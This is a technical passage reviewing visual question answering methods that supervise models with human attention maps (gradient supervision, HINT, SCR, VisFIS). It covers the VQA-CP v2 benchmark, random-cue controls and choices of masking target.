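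The approximation is also doubtful here. Teney and colleagues assume that an example and its counterfactual are close enough for higher-order terms to vanish, but masking most of the boxes in a photograph is a large change. In a non-linear network, the gradient at the original image may then be a poor guide to the score at the masked one, so whether the method helps has to be tested experimentally.

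### The focused test set

Because the VQA-CP v2 test split is a poor test of reliance on spurious regions, Teney and colleagues built a second test set, called "focused". It contains the VQA-CP test questions that have a human attention map. For each image, it keeps only the boxes with a score of at least 0.8, where the mean attention inside the box is at least four times the mean outside. They also chose this threshold by hand.

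This is the keep test, scored by accuracy. In the street photograph, the hydrant box stays at 0.93, while the boxes for the street and the fire engine are removed. A model that uses the hydrant should be more likely to answer correctly, because the distractions are gone. A model that inferred "red" from the fire engine loses its evidence. A model that answers from the wording of the question gives the same answer as before, which in VQA-CP v2 is usually wrong. Both shortcuts should therefore lead to a low score.

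However, a low score can have other causes. A model trained on 36 boxes may perform poorly with three, even if it is well grounded. The models trained on masked copies have also learned to associate missing boxes with all-zero labels, and every focused image has missing boxes. If this lowers all answer scores equally, the highest-scoring answer and the accuracy stay the same, but it may lower some scores more than others.

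Teney and colleagues don't give the size of the focused set. Selvaraju and colleagues count 40,554 usable maps in the whole dataset. About 30,000 of those are in the training split, which would leave roughly 10,000 for testing.

### Results on VQA-CP v2

Teney and colleagues applied their method to two baselines. The weaker one is UpDn, trained and tested only on "other" questions, whose answers are not yes, no or a number. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

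| UpDn, "other" questions only | Validation | VQA-CP test | Focused test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.7 | 43.3 | 40.6 |
| With masked copies | 55.9 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| With masked copies and gradient supervision | 56.1 | 44.7 | 38.3 |

Training on the masked copies raised accuracy by 1.7 points on the VQA-CP test and by 1.2 on the validation set. It made no difference on the focused test, which was meant to measure what this training should improve. Adding gradient supervision lowered accuracy on the focused test by 2.3 points. If that test has about 10,000 questions, chance in which questions were included is unlikely to explain the drop alone, though variation between training runs could.

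The stronger baseline adds *unshuffling*, an earlier method by the same three researchers. Unshuffling divides the training data into groups with different statistics and favours patterns that hold in all of them. This baseline handles all question types.

| Stronger baseline | Question type | With masked copies | Plus gradient supervision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | All | 63.3 | 62.4 | −0.9 |
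| | Yes/no | 79.4 | 77.8 | −1.6 |
| | Number | 45.5 | 43.8 | −1.7 |
| | Other | 53.7 | 53.6 | −0.1 |
| VQA-CP test | All | 46.0 | 46.8 | +0.8 |
| | Yes/no | 61.3 | 64.5 | +3.2 |
| | Number | 15.6 | 15.3 | −0.3 |
| | Other | 46.0 | 45.9 | −0.1 |
| Focused test | All | 44.2 | 46.2 | +2.0 |
| | Yes/no | 57.3 | 63.5 | +6.2 |
| | Number | 9.2 | 10.5 | +1.3 |
| | Other | 42.2 | 41.4 | −0.8 |

These figures are the same in the preprint and the version published at ECCV, a computer vision conference. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves on most question types with each addition, and that the focused test shows the expected improvement more clearly than the VQA-CP test. The totals for the stronger baseline are consistent with this, rising 2.0 points on the focused test and 0.8 on the VQA-CP test.

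The results by question type are mixed. The tables allow eight comparisons by question type between models with and without gradient supervision, across both baselines and both of these tests. Accuracy was higher with gradient supervision in three and lower in five. The rise in the VQA-CP total comes entirely from yes/no questions. The totals imply that these make up about 30% of the test split, so a gain of 3.2 points on them adds about one point to the total, slightly more than the whole improvement.

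The results on yes/no questions are also the least reliable, as Teney and colleagues warn in their supplement. A model that answers these questions at random, or always gives the same answer, can score 62% or more, so a bug or a lucky random seed could produce a good result. For this reason, they report accuracy on "other" questions separately. Gradient supervision lowered that accuracy in all four comparisons.

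The design of VQA-CP v2 makes it especially easy to improve on yes/no questions. If "yes" is the usual training answer for questions with a certain opening, "no" tends to be the usual test answer. Any training that weakens the model's preference for the usual training answer can therefore raise its score. All-zero labels might do this even when the mask is in the wrong place (see the next section).

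The effect of the masked copies on the stronger baseline is harder to judge, because the paper doesn't report a result for that baseline without them. The nearest comparison is the published result for unshuffling, which the paper lists among earlier methods. The list also includes SAN and UpDn, which have no specific mechanism to counter language priors, and GVQA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced together with VQA-CP. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and later Grand and Belinkov, trained models against an adversary that receives only the question. RUBi gives less weight in training to questions that a question-only model already answers correctly. A 2019 model by Teney and van den Hengel looks up additional data while answering.

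| Method, VQA-CP test | Other | Yes/no | Number | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 21.7 | 38.4 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| GVQA | 22.1 | 58.0 | 13.7 | 31.3 |
| UpDn | 34.5 | 62.4 | 15.1 | 39.1 |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 36.6 | 65.5 | 15.9 | 42.0 |
| Grand and Belinkov | 40.8 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| Unshuffling | 47.2 | 47.7 | 14.4 | 42.4 |
| Teney and van den Hengel | 44.3 | 58.2 | 29.5 | 46.0 |
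| RUBi | 43.2 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 47.1 |
| Stronger baseline with masked copies | 46.0 | 61.3 | 15.6 | 46.0 |
| The same with gradient supervision | 45.9 | 64.5 | 15.3 | 46.8 |

Adding masked copies to unshuffling raises the score by 3.6 points overall and 13.6 points on yes/no questions, but lowers it by 1.2 points on "other" questions. The results with and without masked copies may come from different training runs or settings, so these differences are only rough estimates of the masked copies' effect. They follow the same pattern as the differences for gradient supervision.

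The table also shows that the 1.7-point gain for the weaker baseline is much smaller than the 8.8-point difference between two versions of UpDn, which has nothing to do with human attention. UpDn scores 34.5% on "other" questions in the earlier work and 43.3% in Teney and colleagues' version, before they add any masking. Their version trains on "other" questions alone and may differ in further implementation details.

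RUBi has the highest total. Teney and colleagues object that the earlier methods exploit knowledge of how Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP, which their own masking method doesn't need. However, they include unshuffling among the methods that use this knowledge, so their best result still depends on it indirectly.

They also criticise the common use of the VQA-CP test split to choose between versions of a model, and they held out their 8,000 validation questions to avoid it. But validation accuracy for the stronger baseline fell by 0.9 points with gradient supervision, so choosing by that figure alone would have meant leaving gradient supervision out. The paper doesn't give the value of $\lambda$ for this experiment or explain how they chose it. It gives a single figure for each model, with no indication of how much results vary between training runs. The same three researchers, with three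 further co-authors, returned to the problems of testing on VQA-CP that year in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing: An Example of Goodhart's Law* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020). They describe VQA-CP as the standard OOD benchmark for the task. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

HINT was the obvious method to compare with. It also trains on VQA-HAT maps and adjusts the model's gradients, but it doesn't mask anything. Teney and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They report that they could not reproduce any of its published performance, even after long discussions with its authors, and that its results were extremely sensitive to one setting.

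### Removing objects from COCO photographs

Teney and colleagues also tested gradient supervision on a simpler task, listing which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. The photographs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes that also supplied the images for VQA v2. Many of these objects usually appear together, such as bicycles with people and traffic lights with cars, so a model can guess one from the other.

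The counterfactual examples are cleaner here than in the VQA experiment. Agarwal and colleagues had already used an inpainting network to remove objects and fill the gaps with plausible background. For example, removing the surfer from a photograph might leave a surfboard with nobody on it. The removed object's label changes from 1 to 0 and all other labels stay the same, so the model must still recognise the surfboard.

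The classifier is a small network that receives the average of the photograph's region features. It trained on about 322,000 original and edited images. The three test sets were 3,361 original images, 3,361 edited ones, and a "hard" subset of 614 edited images with combinations of objects that never occur in training. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images that contain an object above images that do not, averaged over the 80 kinds of object.

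| Training | Original images | Edited images | Hard edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Original and edited images | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Plus gradient supervision | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| Plus gradient supervision with random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

Most of the improvement on edited images, 5.9 of the 7.1 points, comes from adding edited images to the training data. Part of that gain may arise because the same inpainting network produced the training and test edits, so the classifier could learn to recognise the network's traces and treat them as a sign that something is missing. The classifier could also learn which combinations of objects are common after editing. On the hard images, where the combinations are new, the gain from edited training data is only 1.2 points.

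Gradient supervision adds 0.8, 1.2 and 1.7 points on the three test sets, so it helps most where learned combinations help least. These results are much better evidence for the method than the VQA results, particularly because they include a control. The control, in the last row of the table, uses the same training images but takes the gradient target from randomly paired images instead of from an original and its edited copy. The benefit disappears, so it depends on the correct pairs, and constraining the gradient in an arbitrary direction does not have the same effect.

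Correct pairs also mattered for text. Teney and colleagues trained a small classifier on film reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment. Gradient supervision raised its accuracy on edited test reviews from 88.7% to 91.2%, but with random pairs accuracy fell to 52.0%, about chance. The drop was larger than on COCO, perhaps because the weight $\lambda$ was 20, large enough for the wrong gradient directions to outweigh the labels.

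More recent results on text are mixed. Erskine and colleagues tested gradient supervision on small datasets of film reviews and news articles. With 500 training reviews, it reached 75.8% accuracy, against 75.4% for ordinary training. When only half of the reviews had a counterfactual, accuracy fell to 53.9%. On news articles with four possible topics, accuracy similarly fell from about 70% to below 30%.

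That sensitivity would be a concern for VQA-HAT, where only about 7% of training questions have a map. The VQA models of 2020 did not collapse, so a shortage of pairs does not necessarily make the method fail. Erskine and colleagues also tried a less strict loss, which depends only on whether, and how steeply, the true class's score falls towards the counterfactual. On news articles it was more accurate than gradient supervision and lost at most half a point with half the pairs. But on 500 film reviews it reached only 67.6%, well below ordinary training.

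The random pairs in the COCO experiment do not test whether the choice of region matters, because every edited image still had a real object removed and only the pairing was random. To test the choice of region in VQA, one would mask the same number of boxes at random, keep the all-zero labels and train the model in the same way. Teney and colleagues report neither this control nor random pairs for VQA. Their best VQA evidence for masking is the 1.7-point gain on "other" questions, but that gain could come from training on incomplete images with all-zero labels, regardless of whether the masked regions were the ones people attended to.

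## The random-cue control

Also in 2020, Shrestha and colleagues ran the kind of control that Teney and colleagues left out, but on two related methods, HINT and SCR. Both adjust how strongly the answer depends on each image region instead of masking regions. Both had raised UpDn's accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test split by 7 to 10 points. Shrestha and colleagues got gains of the same size after replacing the human data with random numbers.

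### Aligning gradients with human maps

Both methods start from a trained UpDn model and measure how sensitive an answer $a$ is to each box. For a box with feature vector $v_i$, the sensitivity is

$$S(a, v_i) = \left(\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid Q, I)\right)^{\top} \mathbf{1}$$

Multiplying by a vector of ones adds up the gradient's 2,048 entries, so $S$ is the rate at which the answer's probability rises when every number in the box's vector increases by the same small amount. This is a crude measure of importance because positive and negative entries cancel, so a box can matter a lot and still have a sensitivity near zero.

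The gradient is nevertheless closer to what masking measures than attention is. Selvaraju and colleagues, who developed HINT, masked boxes one at a time and recorded the change in the predicted answer's score. The ranking of boxes by this change correlated at 0.48 with the ranking by gradient and at 0.10 with the ranking by attention weight. Training the attention weights to match human maps did not improve VQA-CP accuracy, which was 39.4% with this training and 39.5% without it.

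HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) ranks the boxes twice, once by their human attention scores and once by the sensitivity of the correct answer $a^*$. The loss penalises every pair of boxes that the two rankings put in opposite orders. If $M$ is the set of such pairs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r,r') \in M} \left| S(a^*, v_r) - S(a^*, v_{r'}) \right| + \lambda L_{\text{main}}$$

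where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the usual loss on the answers. HINT compares rankings because human scores lie between 0 and 1 while sensitivities have no fixed range.

SCR (self-critical reasoning) is less demanding about the human data. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, require only a set $R$ of six boxes that probably includes the most relevant one. Their first penalty is

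$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i \in R} \sum_{j \notin R} \max\left(S(a^*, v_j) - S(a^*, v_i),\, 0\right)$$

This is zero once some box in $R$ matters at least as much to the correct answer as every box outside $R$. Let $v^*$ be the box that gives the minimum. The second penalty discourages wrong answers from relying on that box:

$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a)\left(S(a, v^*) - S(a^*, v^*)\right)$$

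Here $B$ contains up to five wrong answers that the model rates above the correct one. The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle". In Wu and Mooney's example, a man is eating a banana and the model answers "hot dog", a more common answer in training, even though the box containing the banana influences it most.

Suppose the sensitivity of "red" in the hydrant photograph is 0.4 for the hydrant box and 0.7 for the fire engine box, but people rated the hydrant higher. HINT adds 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to the loss for this pair. If these are the only two boxes and $R$ contains just the hydrant, SCR's first penalty is also 0.3. If the model prefers "yellow" to "red", and the sensitivity of "yellow" to the hydrant box is 0.6, the second penalty is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the weight for "yellow".

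Wu and Mooney's own results gave an early sign that the exact regions might not matter much. Accuracy on VQA-CP was 49.2% when they built $R$ from VQA-HAT maps, 49.5% when they used explanations that people had written for the answers, and 48.5% when they used the nouns in the question and answer. The sets built from nouns needed no extra annotation and contained only 54–57% of the boxes in the sets built from human data.

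### Retraining with the wrong regions

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained UpDn model with HINT on the questions that have VQA-HAT maps, and with SCR on the questions that have written explanations. They then repeated the training with three kinds of bad cue:

- **Inverted:** each relevance score $s$ becomes $1 - s$, so the boxes people ignored count as the most relevant.
- **Fixed random:** each box gets a random score between 0 and 1, which it keeps throughout training.
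- **Changing random:** the boxes get new random scores in every pass through the data.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last column is for models trained on VQA v2 instead of VQA-CP.

| Method and cues | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP training | VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no cues | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
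| HINT, fixed random | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human | 49.1 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 49.2 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 49.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random | 49.2 | 69.6 | 61.5 |

The choice of cue changes accuracy on the VQA-CP test by at most 0.2 points, while the methods add 8 or 9 points. Teney and colleagues could not reproduce HINT's published gain, but Shrestha and colleagues did, so the control does not simply compare failed versions of HINT.

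To test for differences, they computed each model's accuracy, averaged over the five runs, on 5,000 non-overlapping subsets of the test questions. They compared these accuracies with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. Comparisons between versions of the same method gave p-values of 0.3 or more, and comparisons with the baseline gave p-values that rounded to zero. A high p-value does not prove that two versions are equally accurate, but if the subsets cover the whole test split, the test would probably have detected a difference much above 0.3 points.

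Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often two models agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong on the same question. HINT with human cues agreed with the baseline on 83.6% of questions. Given the net gain of 8 points, about 12% of questions must have gone from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. HINT with human cues agreed with the other versions of HINT on 90–92% of questions, and the range for SCR was similar. Shrestha and colleagues take this to suggest that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways. However, the two random versions of HINT agreed with each other on 96.9% of questions, so human cues apparently affect which questions the model gets right, even if not how many.

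The results by question type, from the paper's appendix, show where the gains come from.

| VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no cues | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, fixed random | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, inverted | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| SCR, fixed random | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on yes/no questions. For SCR, human and random cues give equal total accuracy, but their results differ by question type. On "other" questions, human cues give 48.0% and random cues 45.1%, which is below the baseline, but random cues make up for this on yes/no questions. The 2.9-point difference on "other" questions is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of region has some effect on accuracy, although human cues beat the baseline on these questions by only 0.8 points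 and the significance tests covered only total accuracy.

Human cues did improve grounding a little, but this improvement did not raise total accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues call a correct answer improperly grounded if the box with the highest sensitivity is not among the three that the human data rank as most relevant. By this measure, 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's were improperly grounded. These rates are high, but they are lower than those of the versions with bad cues and lower than the 92% or so expected from picking one of 36 boxes at random. The measure is strict, since a box ranked fourth counts as a failure even if it heavily overlaps one of the top three. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.10 with human cues, 0.05–0.06 with random ones and 0.01 for the baseline.

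### Pushing every answer towards zero

If the regions don't explain the gain, something else about the training must. Shrestha and colleagues point out that training accuracy on VQA-CP drops by 8 to 14 points and validation accuracy on VQA v2 by 3 to 5 (last two columns of the first table). They argue that both methods make the model forget the language prior, which helps when the usual answers change between training and test and hurts when they stay the same.

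Shrestha and colleagues add that a grounded model would also improve on the training data. This is too strict, because a model that stops memorising answers can lose training accuracy while getting better at the task. The drop on VQA v2 validation questions is stronger evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain on those questions, from 62.9% to 63.4%, but they fine-tuned on the whole training set. When Shrestha and colleagues used only the questions with cues, as on VQA-CP, accuracy fell steadily during fine-tuning.

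To test their explanation, they built a regulariser that uses neither cues nor sensitivities. It adds a second target, in which every answer has a label of zero:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0})$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for UpDn. $P$ holds the predicted probabilities of the candidate answers, and $A$ holds their correct labels. The model first goes through ordinary training on the full training split. Fine-tuning it with this loss on a fixed 1% of the questions, about 4,400, raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.9%. Drawing a new 1% in every pass gave 48.5%, and using all the questions gave 48.2%.

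A little algebra shows what this loss asks for. Binary cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms combine into

$$L = (1+\lambda)\, \text{BCE}\!\left(P, \frac{A}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the value in the paper's main text (the appendix has 2), this is the same as halving every label. A model that fitted the halved labels perfectly would rank the answers as before, so the benefit presumably arises during training, before the model reaches that fit. The zero target pushes down each answer's raw score in proportion to its current probability. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1, the push on "no" is nine times as strong. This narrows the gap between their scores, which probably makes it easier for the image to change the answer. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more frequent answer in training and "yes" in the test split, so weakening a habitual "no" improves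 test accuracy.

The results by question type fit this account. The 1% version scores 69.8% on yes/no questions, 28.7 points above the baseline. On "other" questions it gains only 0.6 points and scores 47.8%, almost the same as SCR's 48.0% with human cues. It also loses less accuracy on VQA v2, where it scores 62.6%.

### How VQA-CP rewards guessing

In their paper on Goodhart's law, Teney and colleagues showed how well a method can score on VQA-CP without grounding. Their simplest method exploits the reversed answer frequencies in the test split by ignoring the image and guessing at random, giving higher probability to answers that were rarer in training. A second method always discards the top answer of a trained UpDn. The third adds copies of the training questions paired with images from other questions, and applies a penalty with weight $\lambda$ when the model gives the original correct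 answer to these copies.

| Method | Held-out training questions | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| Inverted guessing | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Top answer struck out | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Random images, $\lambda = 5$ | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
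| Random images, $\lambda = 12$ | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 57.2 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method the paper lists on yes/no and number questions, so high scores on these questions are not evidence that a model uses the image.

The last two rows show why it is risky to choose between versions of a model by their scores on the test split, which was common because VQA-CP has no official validation set. The version with the highest test total uses $\lambda = 12$, but it scores barely higher than UpDn on "other" questions and loses 10.5 points on held-out questions from the training distribution. Wu and Mooney also compared SCR's loss weights on the VQA-CP test data, but their totals changed by only about a point across the weights they tried.

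Most researchers checked in-distribution accuracy by retraining on VQA v2, which makes this loss look smaller (2.7 points instead of 10.5). Answers in VQA v2 are more evenly distributed, so a method that works by reversing the usual answers has less effect there. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and judging methods on "other" questions. When they trained on those questions alone, random images still raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0%, but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.3 points. They think a modest trade-off like this may be a real improvement in generalisation.

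They also noticed that the questions with human attention maps have answers distributed more like those in the test split. Fine-tuning on these questions could raise accuracy whatever the maps contain. Shrestha and colleagues' random cues can't rule this out for HINT, because every version of HINT trained on the same questions. But such a bias isn't necessary for a gain of this size, since their regulariser achieved one with randomly chosen questions.

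VQA-CP also tested only a narrow range of shortcuts. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) collected VQA v2 questions on which simple rules combining words and visible objects give the wrong answer, and found that existing methods for reducing bias were largely ineffective on them. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue more generally that models can pass OOD tests by exploiting shortcuts, which would explain why researchers have struggled to relate OOD accuracy to grounding.

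### Whether the cues were good enough

Human cues could also have failed because the boxes they pointed to lacked the evidence. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined this on GQA, where the relevant objects are known. Only 30% of its training questions had box features containing all the relevant information. Choosing boxes by location alone marked 5.4 per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when their content also had to match.

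To fix this, they described each box with word vectors for its name and attributes, so they could correct wrong objects and add missing ones in the training data. They then tested UpDn on OOD questions for which the detector had found all the evidence.

| Training | No cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's features, boxes matched by location | 55.9 | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| Corrected features, boxes matched by location | 62.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
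| Corrected features, boxes matched by content too | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

With corrected features, HINT and SCR add 1.6 to 1.8 points, of which 0.4 to 0.7 come from choosing the boxes more accurately. This is some evidence that the right regions can help when the model has access to what they show. There was no random-cue control, so the rest of the gain could still come from regularisation. HINT also lowered the accuracy of a second model, LXMERT, and the corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. VISFIS, a later method that combines several objectives, does better with the right regions than with random ones.

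### Masked copies with all-zero labels

The masked copies that Teney and colleagues train on have the same target as Shrestha and colleagues' regulariser. For a question $Q$ with image $I$ and masked image $I'$, the added losses are

$$\text{masked copy: } \text{BCE}(P(\cdot \mid Q, I'), \mathbf{0}) \qquad\qquad \text{regulariser: } \text{BCE}(P(\cdot \mid Q, I), \mathbf{0})$$

The two losses differ only in the image, and both penalize any answer the model gives confidently to a familiar question. Part of the gain from masked copies could therefore come from a weaker language prior, regardless of which boxes the mask covers. This is an inference, as neither group compared the two losses.

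There are also reasons to expect masked copies and the regulariser to behave differently. The regulariser contradicts the correct label on the same image, while a model can fit both a masked copy and its original. It could do so by detecting that boxes are missing, which would leave its language prior on complete images largely intact. When Teney and colleagues trained UpDn on "other" questions, masked copies raised in-distribution accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas the regulariser lowered it on VQA v2. Regularisation of the kind Shrestha and colleagues describe does not explain that rise. The 1.7-point gain on the VQA-CP test is less distinctive, since random images gave 2.0 points on the same type of question without human maps. That gain was from a stronger baseline, however.

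Han, Wang and colleagues published the closest control for masking in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021). They tested a method from *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2020) that masks the objects most important to the answer and gives the masked image new labels. Their version used human attention data to help select the objects. They applied it to LMH, a variant of UpDn that gives less weight in training to questions whose answers are easy to guess from the wording.

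| Method | VQA-CP test | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| LMH | 52.7 | 10.6 |
| LMH with masking, human cues | 57.9 | 11.4 |
| LMH with masking, inverted cues | 58.1 | 6.5 |
| LMH with inverse supervision, no masking | 58.1 | 8.7 |

Inverting the cues left accuracy unchanged, as it did for HINT and SCR, but lowered the grounding score. This score is the percentage of right answers for which the model attended to the relevant objects, minus the same percentage for wrong answers. Because the score relies on attention weights, its fall is weak evidence about what the model used, but it is consistent with Shrestha and colleagues' finding that human cues can improve grounding without improving accuracy.

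*Inverse supervision*, in the last row, uses no mask. The model trains twice on each batch of complete images, first with the correct labels and then with its own most confident answers removed from those labels. If this removes every correct answer, the second target is all zeros. Inverse supervision alone matched the gain from masking. When retrained on VQA v2, however, the model scored only 33.2% on yes/no questions and 43.3% overall, compared with 56.4% overall for LMH. On plain UpDn, inverse supervision raised VQA-CP accuracy by 2.2 points, so its effect depends heavily on the baseline. The result for LMH may therefore not carry over to the models that Teney and colleagues used.

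Testing whether the human maps contribute to the training gain would require a control that uses random masks with the same all-zero labels. The random masks should match the attended ones in area and number of boxes. Both versions should train on the same questions, because training on the questions that have maps may itself help. If random masks gave the same gain on "other" questions over several runs, the human maps would have contributed nothing to it.

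The masks would need to be fairly small. If the recipe removes 30 of 36 boxes, a random mask of the same size covers any given box 83% of the time, and the two conditions are nearly identical. With smaller masks, a random one often leaves the hydrant visible while "red" is labeled wrong. Such contradictory labels could lower accuracy, so higher accuracy with the attended masks would not prove that the model had learned to use the hydrant. A third condition, with complete images and all-zero labels for the same questions, would measure the effect of contradictory labels alone.

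## Masking relevant and irrelevant regions in one training objective

VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision), introduced by Ying and colleagues in 2022, trains a VQA model on each image in three forms: complete, with only the relevant boxes visible, and with only the irrelevant boxes visible. It also adjusts the model's gradients, as HINT and SCR do. Ying and colleagues ran a random-cue control on VisFIS, and this time the gain disappeared when the regions were random.

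### The four added losses

Let $x_e$ be the image with only the relevant boxes visible and $x_u$ the image with only the irrelevant boxes visible. Let $f(x)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the candidate answers, and $y$ the correct answer. Two of the losses use masking:

$$L_{\text{Suff}} = \text{CE}(f(x_e),\, y) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{Unc}} = \text{KL}(U \,\|\, f(x_u))$$

The sufficiency loss $L_{\text{Suff}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy and trains the model to answer "red" from the hydrant alone. When the mask covers the hydrant, the uncertainty loss $L_{\text{Unc}}$ uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's output is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every candidate answer the same probability.

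The other two losses act on a vector $\tilde{e}$ with one importance value for each box. As in HINT, the value is the sum of the gradient's entries for that box, and VisFIS then scales the whole vector to length 1. With $e$ for the human relevance scores, the losses are

$$L_{\text{Inv}} = \sum_{i\ \text{irrelevant}} |\tilde{e}_i| \qquad\qquad L_{\text{Align}} = 1 - \cos(e, \tilde{e})$$

The invariance loss $L_{\text{Inv}}$ penalises any importance on irrelevant boxes, and the alignment loss $L_{\text{Align}}$ rewards agreement with the human scores. (The paper gives the alignment loss as the cosine itself, but minimising that would push the two apart.)

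Suppose the score for "red" has a sensitivity of 3 to the hydrant box and 4 to the fire engine box, and the human scores are 1 and 0. Scaled to length 1, the sensitivities are 0.6 and 0.8, so $L_{\text{Inv}}$ is 0.8 and $L_{\text{Align}}$ is 0.4. Both would be 0 if the model relied on the hydrant alone. If the detector draws two boxes around the hydrant and the model uses only one, $L_{\text{Inv}}$ is still 0, but $L_{\text{Align}}$ is $1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.29$, because it is lowest when the model is equally sensitive to both boxes.

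VisFIS adds all four losses to the usual loss on the answers. For UpDn, each has a weight of 1.

### A uniform output or any answer but the true one

Teney and colleagues gave their masked copies a label of zero for every answer. A model whose probabilities must add up to 1 cannot match that label, so it needs another target for images without evidence. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) considered several such targets for image classifiers. They removed the main object from photographs and trained the classifier to predict any class except the original one, with the loss $-\log(1 - p_y)$.

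That loss is low whenever the model gives the true answer a low probability, even if it is confident in a wrong answer. The table compares this loss with the uncertainty loss for an invented question with four colours as possible answers, after the mask has covered the red hydrant.

| Output (red, yellow, white, blue) | Loss for "anything but red" | Loss for a uniform output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
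| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The target "anything but red" favours a model that confidently switches to "yellow" over one that spreads its probability evenly. Training on it also encourages this switch, because the gradient raises the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, and so raises the runner-up most. The uniform target penalises confidence in "yellow" as much as in "red".

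Chang and colleagues also tried the uniform target and report that it worked poorly for removing spurious correlations. Their Waterbirds experiment suggests a possible reason. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the waterbirds in training appear against water. With only two classes, "anything but waterbird" means "landbird", so the loss trains the classifier to label an empty lake a landbird. This reverses the shortcut instead of removing it, and the reversed shortcut improves accuracy on a test set with the backgrounds swapped. Accuracy on that test set rose from 76.1% to 85.6%, while accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell from 98.4% to 95.2%. The gain may therefore come partly from the same kind of inversion that raises scores on VQA-CP.

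A uniform output may not be the right target for VQA either. If the hydrant is hidden and the question asks for its colour, "red" and "yellow" are still better guesses than "two" or "tennis". The best estimate without the image is the language prior $P(a \mid Q)$, and the uncertainty loss trains the model not to use it when the visual evidence is missing. This is reasonable if the usual answers may change between training and test. Ying and colleagues do not directly compare the two targets, so we can't tell from their results which is better for VQA.

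### What replaces a masked box

UpDn receives a fixed number of box vectors, so each masked vector has to be replaced with another. Ying and colleagues compared five replacements by accuracy on held-out CLEVR-XAI questions. They trained one set of models with the alignment loss alone, measuring importance by leaving out one box at a time, and another set with the sufficiency loss as well.

| Replacement for a masked box | Alignment | Alignment and sufficiency |
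|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 68.41 | 68.55 |
| All −1 | 68.29 | 70.67 |
| The original vector plus Gaussian noise | 68.80 | 69.94 |
| A random box from the same batch | 67.54 | 69.25 |
| Numbers shuffled within and between masked boxes | 43.10 | 46.10 |

They chose the vector of −1s because it had the highest average, though it beat Gaussian noise by only 0.1 points. Shuffling performed very badly, presumably because each position in a box vector has its own meaning, so moving a number changes what it represents.

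The choice can matter even more for pixels. On the swapped-background test, Chang and colleagues got 85.6% when an inpainting network filled the gap left by the bird, 81.9% with plain grey and 71.7% with shuffled pixels, which was worse than no masking. The outline of a mask can also reveal the object or mislead the model, so Chang and colleagues masked whole rectangles in another experiment. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports wrong predictions caused by the mask's shape.

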